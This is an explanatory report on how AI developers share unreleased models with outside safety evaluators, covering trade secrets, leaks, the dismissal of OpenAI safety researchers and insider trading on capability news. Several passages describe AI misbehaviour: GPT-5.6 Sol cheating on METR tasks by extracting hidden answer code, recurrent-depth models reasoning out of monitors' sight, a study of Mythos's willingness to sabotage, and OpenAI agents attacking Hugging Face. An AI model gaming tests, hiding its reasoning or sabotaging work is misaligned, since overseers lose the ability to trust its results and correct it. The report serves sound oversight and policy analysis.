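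Developers usually guard this pretraining metric closely, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. But OpenAI published its figures in autumn 2026. On a sample of company code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use the metric to agree on limits to AI development. He acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that.

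### Training a rival on a model's answers

A competitor can also benefit from a secret without learning it. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. If the teacher answers a prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the student's training minimises

−Σ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer. The student gradually becomes more likely to answer as the teacher would. With the teacher's log-probabilities, it can also learn how the teacher rated the words it did not choose. The student's developer finds out nothing about the teacher's architecture or training recipe, but it gets some of the abilities they produced.

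Raw chains of thought are especially useful for distillation because they contain the intermediate steps as well as the answer. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on 20 November 2026, treats distillation as a safety and national security problem and stresses the protection of exact reasoning traces. It describes defences for individual requests and efforts to detect and disrupt coordinated campaigns, and it reports how well OpenAI's models resist attempts to extract their reasoning. The post is evidence that OpenAI takes distillation seriously, but it deals with people who extract capabilities from the company's services, not with safety researchers in particular.

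Research access could still help a rival train a model. An evaluation with 5,000 runs of 20,000 tokens each would produce 100 million tokens. That is far too few to pretrain a frontier model, which takes trillions, but could be enough to help fine-tune one on a particular skill. A safety nonprofit has no competing model to train, so the more realistic danger is theft of its stored outputs or login. The thief who spent about $600,000 of METR's credits in March 2026 could in principle have used them to collect training data, although only from public models.

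Once a model is on sale, any customer can collect its ordinary answers. If the developer is about to release a model, research access mainly exposes its raw reasoning and makes its answers available a few weeks early. Research access exposes more when the model never goes on sale. The developer can reduce the risk by keeping the reasoning on its own servers and letting researchers take away only the excerpts they need.

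### What a secret is worth

One way to value a secret is to ask how much computing power it would save a rival. Suppose that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of g each year. Over m months, they reduce it by a factor of

g^(m/12)

A rival that is m months behind in its methods, and suddenly learns everything the leader has discovered since, could train as if it had up to that many times more computing power. The gain for two illustrative values of g is:

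| Leader's advantage in methods | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 3.0 | 6.0 |

If the rival had planned to spend $1 billion on a training run, six months of knowledge would let it get the same result for about $580 million at g = 3, or $410 million at g = 6. It would presumably still spend the full $1 billion and build a better model.

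An outside researcher would learn only part of this. Someone who tests a model for deception might see how the developer rewards it during training but learn nothing about pretraining, data preparation or how the company coordinates its chips. If the researcher learns a tenth of the six-month advantage, again treating gains as multiplicative, the gain falls to g^(0.1 × 6/12), which is 1.06 at g = 3 and 1.09 at g = 6. On the same training run, the rival would save about $53 million or $86 million. A rival that valued the information at even a fraction of these savings would have reason to try to get it.

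The value of g is very uncertain, because measuring it requires comparing how much computing power different generations of methods need for the same result, and developers rarely publish enough to allow this. It probably isn't constant either. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's base models scored much the same from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. Zvi concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in the earlier period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models, so a rival would have gained more from those secrets than from pretraining ones. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

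Algorithmic progress could also speed up. According to Hindustan Times, Pachocki says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's 2026 models, and he warns that a cascade of AI-made discoveries could arrive as soon as 2027. Six months of secrets would then be worth more than today, which gives developers a reason to restrict research access more over time.

The formula also assumes that every secret works like extra computing power, but some don't. The reasoning models OpenAI introduced in 2024 could solve problems that earlier models couldn't, and a rival might not have been able to match that ability just by buying more chips. Other discoveries are worth nothing to a rival that has already made them. An outsider who happens to learn the one idea responsible for most of a company's lead could do far more damage than the tenth assumed above.

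### How secrets already leave developers

Employees who change jobs take far more knowledge with them than most evaluators could learn, and even scrupulous employees can't forget which methods worked at their last company. In January 2026, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, cofounders of the AI company Thinking Machines, moved to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, a member of Thinking Machines' founding team, as Fortune (2026) reported. Later that year, OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead the development of Google's Gemini models, to work on new architectures, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*.

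If a hypothetical developer with 1,000 research staff lost 5% of them to rivals each year, 50 people would leave with detailed knowledge of its methods. It would take many evaluators with narrow access to carry as much knowledge to rivals. But a former employee's knowledge goes out of date, while an evaluator who works with several developers at once may keep returning to each with fresh knowledge of the others. This gives a developer good reason to worry about evaluators, even if its own staff are the larger source of leaks.

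Developers also publish some of what they know. Besides its perplexity figures, OpenAI published a study in November 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports that some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without writing out their steps. A competitor could learn from this finding, although it is general and so much less useful than a working design.

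Espionage is another possible route. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions the 2026 arrest of a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive discussions in OpenAI's meeting rooms. Contractors can learn secrets too. Lawsuits show that developers also worry about losing secrets to each other. In 2025, xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets by hiring its staff, which OpenAI denied. But a lawsuit only establishes what a company alleges, and companies may not detect most leaks or may prefer not to publicise them, so nobody can work out from these cases how often secrets escape by each route.

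OpenAI had also fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He has also said he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. Neither his case nor the better-known 2026 case establishes that an outside researcher leaked an algorithmic secret.

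### The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on the value of monitoring a model's chain of thought, with Wang as a co-author. The fullest account of their dismissal is a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

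In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this. Balesni sent a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

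Korbak had another reason to talk to Greenblatt. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR investigate and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak says the two communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

The investigation caused friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak says he worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote that new reporting and research suggested OpenAI might have limited the audit.

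On 1 September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that Astra used a technique that improved its performance but made it reveal less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some had turned on disappearing messages for their Signal chats with Greenblatt. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

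OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, describes "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had made public. The company denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI told the Journal that it hadn't approved Signal, but that using the app wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

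The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He told the Journal that OpenAI had objected to his dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". He considers disappearing messages a basic security practice. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property.

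Wang, by contrast, says the only reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, but didn't explain what the problem was.

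All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies giving any to The Information. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the researchers mishandled, who received it or when, or whether it found The Information's source. The three say they never received a written explanation. Outsiders can infer very little from OpenAI's silence, because an employer might keep such details private for good legal reasons or to hide retaliation against critics.

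The timing is equally ambiguous. The three had been pressing OpenAI on the issue that The Information reported, which fits their claim of retaliation. But they had also been unusually close to outside researchers, so an honest leak investigation would probably have started with people like them. Disappearing messages make such disputes harder to settle, because neither the company nor the employee can prove whether a deleted chat contained a secret.

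Whatever happened, the dismissals may make staff less willing to help outside evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties. Zvi quotes the three researchers asking OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. Such rules would protect secrets as well as staff. If they specified which channel to use, how long to keep messages and which subjects are off limits, an investigator could later check whether evaluators and employees had complied. Zvi reports that OpenAI says it has developed protocols for its November agreements with input from the assessors.

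### When the secret is also the safety evidence

Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, which is valuable to OpenAI for the same reason that it worries safety researchers. An ordinary language model passes information through each of its layers once before producing a token. With recurrent depth, the model sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one and reuses some layers before producing the token. Understanding AI explains that a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory.

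Looping also means the model has to write less. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes depth as how far a model can think in a single step. In a simplified picture, if a problem takes S steps of reasoning in sequence and the model can do D of them between one token and the next, its chain of thought needs at least

S / D

tokens. A problem with 10,000 steps would need 100 tokens at a depth of 100, but only 50 at a depth of 200. The missing reasoning takes place in the network's internal numbers, which researchers call neuralese, where a person can't read it. Hashim quotes Greenblatt as saying that the news about Astra, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

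OpenAI's system card for Astra acknowledges "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solves a task 20% of the time, Astra would solve it about 68% of the time.

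These tests show that Astra can do more unwritten reasoning, but not why. OpenAI's November study, co-written by Korbak, found that both better pretraining and some architectural changes improve this ability. An evaluator who doesn't know the architecture can't easily separate the two causes. The company could loop less in its next model if looping is mostly responsible, but if the main cause is better pretraining, the problem will probably grow with every stronger model, whatever the architecture.

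Knowledge of the architecture could also give evaluators an earlier warning about unwritten reasoning. They can measure it only once there is a model to test, and by then the developer may have spent a great deal on training. Someone who could read the design before training would know whether the next model would loop its layers more often.

OpenAI has disclosed a little about the design in its own defence. Pachocki wrote in September that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". That depth limits how much thinking the model can do between tokens, but the figure doesn't show how much of it the model uses for hidden reasoning, and outsiders can't check the figure without seeing the architecture. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper calling for developers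 to report on monitorability, which makes it awkward for him to defend secrecy.

But publishing the full design could make safety worse. Pachocki also worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. If looping makes models cheaper and more capable, a detailed description would help every competitor adopt it, including those less interested in monitoring. In this case, there is both a commercial reason and a sincere safety reason for secrecy.

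A safety assessor needs much less detail than a rival would want. To judge how much Astra can reason without writing it out, an assessor mainly needs to know how many layers the information passes through between tokens, how often the model reuses them, and whether OpenAI plans to increase that number. A rival would also want to know which layers to loop, how to keep training stable, and what the company tried first. Since The Information's report, confirming that OpenAI uses the technique would reveal less than it would have in August.

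An assessor could read the source code, check Pachocki's figure and publish only whether it is correct. OpenAI's November agreements allow source code access when an evaluation needs it, while Anthropic excludes model architectures from what its staff may share with METR. The assessor would still remember the rest of the design. Charnock and colleagues suggest separating duties, which an evaluator could do by assigning different people to review different developers' architectures. This would be easier for a large consultancy than for a small nonprofit, where the few people qualified to read the code may be needed at every company.

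## Pre-release capability information and the market

An evaluator who never sees a model's architecture can still learn things a trader would pay for. Anyone who receives an unreleased model knows that it exists, and can guess from the deadline for the report when the developer hopes to release it. A few days of testing show how strong the model is and where it fails. A more restrictive interface can't hide these results, because the evaluator is there to measure them.

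| What the tester learns | Who could profit from it | When it loses its market value |
|---|---|---|
| The model exists | Rivals deciding how fast to train their own | When the developer announces it |
| The likely release date | Rivals timing a launch; people betting on the date | On release |
| How strong it is | Investors in the developer, its rivals, its suppliers and companies whose products it could replace | Soon after customers can try it |
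| Where it fails | Rivals' sales staff; investors betting on a delay | When the developer fixes or discloses the fault |

Most of this information is therefore valuable for only a few weeks or months, but information about a model that the developer never releases could stay secret for years.

Testers can also give information away by answering a seemingly harmless question. METR, which refers to unreleased models only by codename, warns its staff that even confirming they have no access to a model reveals something by exclusion. If an evaluator usually says "no" when asked about access, people will assume that "no comment" means it has access.

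### The Mythos leak and share prices

The best evidence that capability news moves markets comes from a leak in March 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, revealed that Anthropic was testing a model stronger than any it had released. Anthropic had accidentally left about 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible, according to Sharecast News (2026). In one of them, a draft blog post, the company named the model Claude Mythos and warned of "unprecedented cybersecurity risks". The drafts also contained commercial details, including Anthropic's admission, quoted by The Decoder, that the model was very expensive to run and would be very expensive for customers.

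Shares in cybersecurity companies fell the next day. Maliarenko reports that CrowdStrike was down as much as 7.8% and Palo Alto Networks 8.2%, and that a fund tracking the sector lost 6.1%. The fund had already fallen by more than 20% since the start of the year, so investors were already nervous, and it is unclear exactly how much of the day's fall the leak caused. But CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* describes another drop in April, when Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview, even though CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were partners in the limited release.

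Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, so the obvious way for someone who had tested Mythos in February to profit would have been to bet against other companies. A rule against owning shares in the developer would not have prevented that.

### Trading on a developer's secrets

OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a Wired report, says Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff about the firing in an internal message. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades, so it isn't clear whether the bets concerned an unreleased model.

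There may have been other insider trades. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that Unusual Whales, a financial data service, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. The service looked at signs such as a new account placing a large bet, which someone without inside information could also do.

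Prediction markets suit a tester with modest savings. If a contract pays $1 and costs p, and the true probability of the event is q, the expected profit on each contract is

q − p

Suppose a prediction-market contract that pays $1 if a model is released this month costs 40 cents, and an evaluator has good reason to think the chance of release is 90%. Spending $4,000 buys 10,000 contracts, with an expected profit of $5,000. Betting the same $4,000 against the cybersecurity fund on the day after the Mythos leak would have earned about $244. Shares are more attractive to someone with millions to invest, because many prediction markets are so small that a large bet would move the price.

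The largest known case involving an AI developer's employee concerned search data, not AI models. In May 2026 US authorities charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with betting on the company's list of the most-searched people of 2025 before Google published it. Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* summarises the allegation that he risked about $2.7 million and made about $1.2 million. Google said he had used a tool available to all its employees, according to The Western Journal's *Google Employee Charged with Stealing Search Data To Make $1.2 Million*. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges.

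None of these cases involves an outside safety researcher, but they show that the temptation exists, including for a developer's own staff.

### What the law forbids

Insider trading traditionally means trading public securities on material non-public information in breach of a duty of trust, confidence or loyalty. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. When the information concerns an event that may not happen, American courts weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would matter, a test the Supreme Court adopted in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988).

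Mondaq's *DOJ'S Post* describes three overlapping forms of illegal insider trading: insiders trading in their own company's securities, outsiders misusing information that a company entrusted to them, and either group passing the information to someone else who trades. An outside researcher with access to a secret model would usually be liable, if at all, for misusing entrusted information or passing it on.

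A researcher's duty not to trade on confidential information normally comes from their confidentiality agreement, so the agreement's wording matters. In a case against the investor Mark Cuban, a federal judge ruled in 2009 that a promise to keep information secret didn't by itself include a promise not to trade on it. An appeals court set the ruling aside without settling the question. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by adding a sentence to the agreement that forbids trading on the information.

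The law less clearly covers bets on other companies. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, who worked for the drug company Medivation, liable for buying options in a similar company after he learned that Medivation was about to be sold. Medivation's policy had forbidden such trades. A similar question would arise if an evaluator bet against CrowdStrike after testing Mythos, but an AI model and a cybersecurity company are less closely connected than two similar drug makers.

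Prediction markets fall under different rules. Prosecutors charged Spagnuolo with commodities fraud and wire fraud, and Mondaq advises both private and listed companies to review their policies. Under the legal theory behind the charges, OpenAI's secrets are protected even though its shares are not listed on an exchange. The motion to dismiss could test that theory in court.

### What changes with a share offering

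Both companies began preparing to sell shares to the public in June 2026. Anthropic confidentially submitted draft paperwork on 1 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported OpenAI's filing a week later. Only Anthropic has since gone public. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports that the company published its registration statement on 26 October and sold shares at $83 each in November, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November, their first day of trading, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

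OpenAI delayed its initial public offering. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that he thought the company would be ready in 2027 (*OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*, The Standard, 2026).

A share offering restricts what a company can say. In its October notice, Anthropic (2026) said that nobody could sell the shares, or accept offers to buy them, until the registration took effect. Until then, US regulators can treat publicity that stirs up demand for the shares as an illegal offer. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to hold back a report of impressive test results, particularly if it helped write the report.

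Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of securities can sue if the registration statement contains a false statement about something material or omits a material fact that it had to include. The company's lawyers may want to know about a serious fault in a model before the sale, and an outside evaluator could be the one to find it.

Once a company is listed, another US rule, Regulation FD, stops it from giving material news to favoured investors before everyone else. The rule makes an exception for people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. Anthropic can therefore share an unreleased model, without announcing it to the market, with a safety researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

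Anthropic's listing makes pre-release information about its models more valuable to traders. At the first day's closing price the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, so news that moves the shares by 1% changes its value by more than $17 billion. Traders can now trade Anthropic's shares directly instead of guessing which other companies a new Claude model might hurt.

### The FrontierMath dispute

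Confidentiality that protects a developer's secrets can also damage an evaluator's reputation. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Other leading models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, Epoch acknowledged for the first time, in a new version of its paper, that OpenAI had supported the benchmark's creation.

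In a LessWrong forum post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor complained that Epoch had kept the funding secret from many of the people who wrote the problems. According to The Decoder, more than 60 mathematicians were involved. They had signed their own confidentiality agreements to stop the problems from leaking, and the contractor suggested that most expected only Epoch to use the problems.

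Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding, or OpenAI's access to much of the dataset, until around the launch of o3. He apologised and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch had a separate set OpenAI hadn't seen for checking results independently. But Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that this set was still in development and that Epoch hadn't yet verified the 25% score, though he personally thought it was genuine.

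Nobody in the discussion produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Some commenters worried that OpenAI could run the benchmark as often as it liked on small experimental models and keep whichever design scored best, which would help it build stronger models without training on the questions. Several people who had assumed the test was private said they trusted Epoch less, which matters because evaluations are of little use if people don't trust the evaluator.

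OpenAI may have had a good reason to keep the launch of o3 secret, but Epoch could have told its contributors about the funding without mentioning o3. A confidentiality agreement can cover a model's name, abilities and release date, but it shouldn't cover who pays the evaluator or who can see the test questions.

### Ways to keep the information off the market

The most direct remedy is a trading ban in the access agreement. It should cover the developer, its main rivals, companies the model is likely to affect, and prediction markets until the information is public. It could exempt broad index funds, since one company's news rarely moves them much. Anthropic's view that evaluators shouldn't hold its equity is sensible but too narrow, as the fall in cybersecurity shares shows. METR lists forecasting on public prediction markets with possible inside knowledge as an easy mistake for its staff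 to make.

A ban is only useful if someone can catch offenders, and prediction markets have started to punish them. Fortune (2026) reports that a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast traded about $4,000 on the exchange Kalshi with suspiciously good results. Kalshi suspended him for two years and fined him $20,000, and his employer fired him. Polymarket has rewritten its rules to ban trading on contracts where users might have confidential information. But neither market can easily stop a researcher from tipping off a friend.

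Limiting access to a small named team makes trading on pre-release information riskier. If only eight people knew about a model before a suspicious trade, investigators have eight people to question, and a developer can require the evaluator to keep the list of names up to date. The drawback is that fewer colleagues can check the team's work. Codenames are easier to use but less effective. They protect against careless remarks, but if everyone expects a new Claude model in May, a codename won't hide much from someone who learns that the team is busy in April.

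An embargo bars the evaluator from publishing before a set date. This does very little harm to safety when the date is the day of release and the developer receives the findings beforehand. Delays past release are harder to defend, because customers would be using a model whose known faults were still secret. An embargo "until release" also fails for a model kept inside the company, because it could become permanent. A better clause would end the embargo on release or after a fixed period, such as 90 days, whichever comes first, and let the evaluator warn the authorities immediately about a serious danger.

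### Delay or refusal

These remedies leave little reason to refuse access on market grounds alone. Banks, law firms and auditors routinely handle secrets that could move share prices, and companies keep using auditors even though one might trade on the accounts. Anthropic was already sharing Mythos with early-access customers when the news leaked. Adding a few more people under a trading ban would have added some risk, but probably not much.

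A developer could reasonably refuse access to an organisation that won't accept a trading ban or that shares staff with an investment fund. It would also have reason to worry about an evaluator who could bet against the company and then publish a damaging report. It might also ask for a short delay around a share sale, but suspending outside tests for the whole period would remove scrutiny just as the public was deciding whether to buy shares.

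### Findings that would lower a valuation

Market sensitivity can also be an argument for disclosure. A discovery that a model deceives its testers, or that the developer can't safely release it, is commercially sensitive because it is important. Investors would want to know about it, and so would people who own no shares but could be harmed by the model.

Anthropic's prospectus supports this view. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. If investors should consider the risk of catastrophe, a specific test result suggesting that one is more likely could be material too. Suppose a fault has a 5% chance of delaying the next major model, and a delay would cut the company's value by 10%. The expected loss is 0.5% of $1.75 trillion, or nearly $9 billion. These figures are invented, and courts don't apply a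 fixed threshold, but even an unlikely problem can matter a great deal to a company of this size.

Developers can fairly reply that early findings are often wrong. A mistaken report could cost shareholders billions before anyone had repeated the experiment, so the company should have time to check it and respond. That justifies a short embargo, but not letting the company decide whether the finding ever appears, especially since the person deciding may well own shares. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" on safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether he keeps that promise if they see only the findings the company is willing to publish.

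Bad news can also be hard to separate from trade secrets, as with Astra's recurrent depth. A person familiar with past dealings with the developers, cited by The Indian Express, said this kind of overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

Securities law gives investors limited help here. A listed American company has no general duty to disclose every material fact as soon as it learns of it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that withholding information is fraud under the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Registration statements must meet a stricter standard, but a company publishes them only when it sells securities. People who don't own shares can't rely on these rules, so their best protection is an access agreement that lets the evaluator publish.

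## Early access for customers compared with access for safety researchers

Developers let some companies use models that aren't available to the public. Critics of withholding argue that if an unreleased model is safe enough to share with a bank or a software company, security alone can't explain why a developer refuses to share it with a safety researcher. The other reasons could range from a shortage of computing capacity to a dislike of scrutiny.

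Comparing a customer's early access with a researcher's is fair only if both would get roughly the same thing. They should have the same version of the model, with the same safeguards. The form of access should also match, since a developer could safely let a bank send prompts and still have good reason to keep a researcher away from the model's activations. Duration and volume of output should be similar too, because an account that lasts for months gives a thief more time than one that expires after a week, and more output gives a rival more to train on. Finally, the two contracts should impose similar liability if something goes wrong.

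### Who received Mythos

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, lists eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic had also given the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks, and Anthropic had no plans to make it generally available.

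None of the eleven is a safety research group. Anthropic didn't name the other organisations, so one of them could be, but its criterion makes that unlikely.

Google's place on the list weakens the competitive argument for withholding, because Google trains its own frontier models. Anthropic evidently thought that securing Google's software was worth letting a rival use its best model, and a safety nonprofit doesn't compete with Anthropic.

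In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members, which included power, water, healthcare and communications providers, had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also reportedly received access (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

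Anthropic listed "safety testers" among its priorities for later expansions. In August, however, it said the continuing expansion was focused on those who protect critical infrastructure.

Mythos 5 followed on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered it to organisations that already had Mythos Preview and lifted some of its safeguards for them. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, which had stronger restrictions. By November Anthropic had reached Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. The page mentions no equivalent programme for AI safety researchers.

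That exclusion may now hinder researchers' ordinary scientific work fairly little. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and they scored 74.6% and 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Those are Anthropic's own figures for one benchmark, and they don't measure how often Fable's safeguards interrupt safety research. The exclusion mattered more in April and May, when Anthropic had no public model of this class.

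### Evaluators had Mythos too

Some safety organisations did use Mythos outside Glasswing. METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its limited release, according to an unofficial online summary titled *METR*. On an unpublished machine-learning task, the model rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find, implement and test those insights. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how the UK's AISI examined the model's willingness to sabotage work.

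Anthropic gave Mythos to evaluators to study and to businesses to use, so it would be wrong to say that it trusted businesses with the model but not safety researchers. METR's result also suggests why safety researchers would want the model to do research work for them, since much of their job is coming up with research ideas and testing them.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators and cyberdefenders. A researcher who wants to use a model to speed up alignment experiments doesn't belong to any of these groups, because they aren't assessing the model on anyone's behalf or protecting infrastructure such as hospitals and power grids.

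### OpenAI's programmes

In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers in general to apply for early access to its next frontier models, with applications open until 10 January 2025. The company suggested that they build new evaluations or create controlled demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. Both involve studying the model, so even this offer did little for researchers who wanted to use it as a research assistant. Since then, OpenAI's best-documented safety access has gone to established evaluators.

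OpenAI built a more permanent programme for customers, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it introduced in February 2026. By May the programme had three tiers, according to The Machine Herald (2026): the public model with its standard restrictions, a middle tier with looser filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber at the top. A safety researcher who studies AI-driven hacking might qualify, but looser cyber filters wouldn't help a researcher whose requests about training models keep getting blocked.

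Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is similar. In October Anthropic expanded it to three tiers and moved the Glasswing partners into the Specialized Access tier. Both companies can evidently vet outsiders and remove particular safeguards for them.

Apollo Research did not have access to a version of Claude Fable without its strict filters on AI research, according to a reply in the discussion under Nardo's July post. Fable was already on sale to the public, so secrecy couldn't explain this, although Anthropic might still have worried about misuse. A METR employee added that always having to work with those filters would be "pretty bad" for measuring a model's ability to do AI research. With the filters on, an evaluator can't easily tell whether the model failed a task or the filter stopped it.

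### METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI provides the clearest counter-example to the critics. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave METR the final version through its API, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and access to the raw chain of thought. METR (2026) published its findings on 26 June, the day OpenAI began a preview for about 20 companies. METR could therefore test the model with fewer safeguards and see more of its reasoning than a typical customer would.

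| | Glasswing partners | METR testing GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5, neither open to the public | Final version, before public release |
| Safeguards | Some lifted for Mythos 5 | One version without the usual safeguards |
| Form of access | Sampling through an API or cloud platform | Sampling through an API, plus raw chain of thought |
| Duration | Months | Not published |
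| Volume | Up to $100 million in credits, shared among participants | Not published |
| Contract | Security requirements; liability terms not published | Confidentiality agreement; OpenAI had to approve METR's post |
| Purpose | Find and fix flaws in software | Measure the model's capabilities |

METR needed the extra access because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, but tasks of more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered neither estimate robust.

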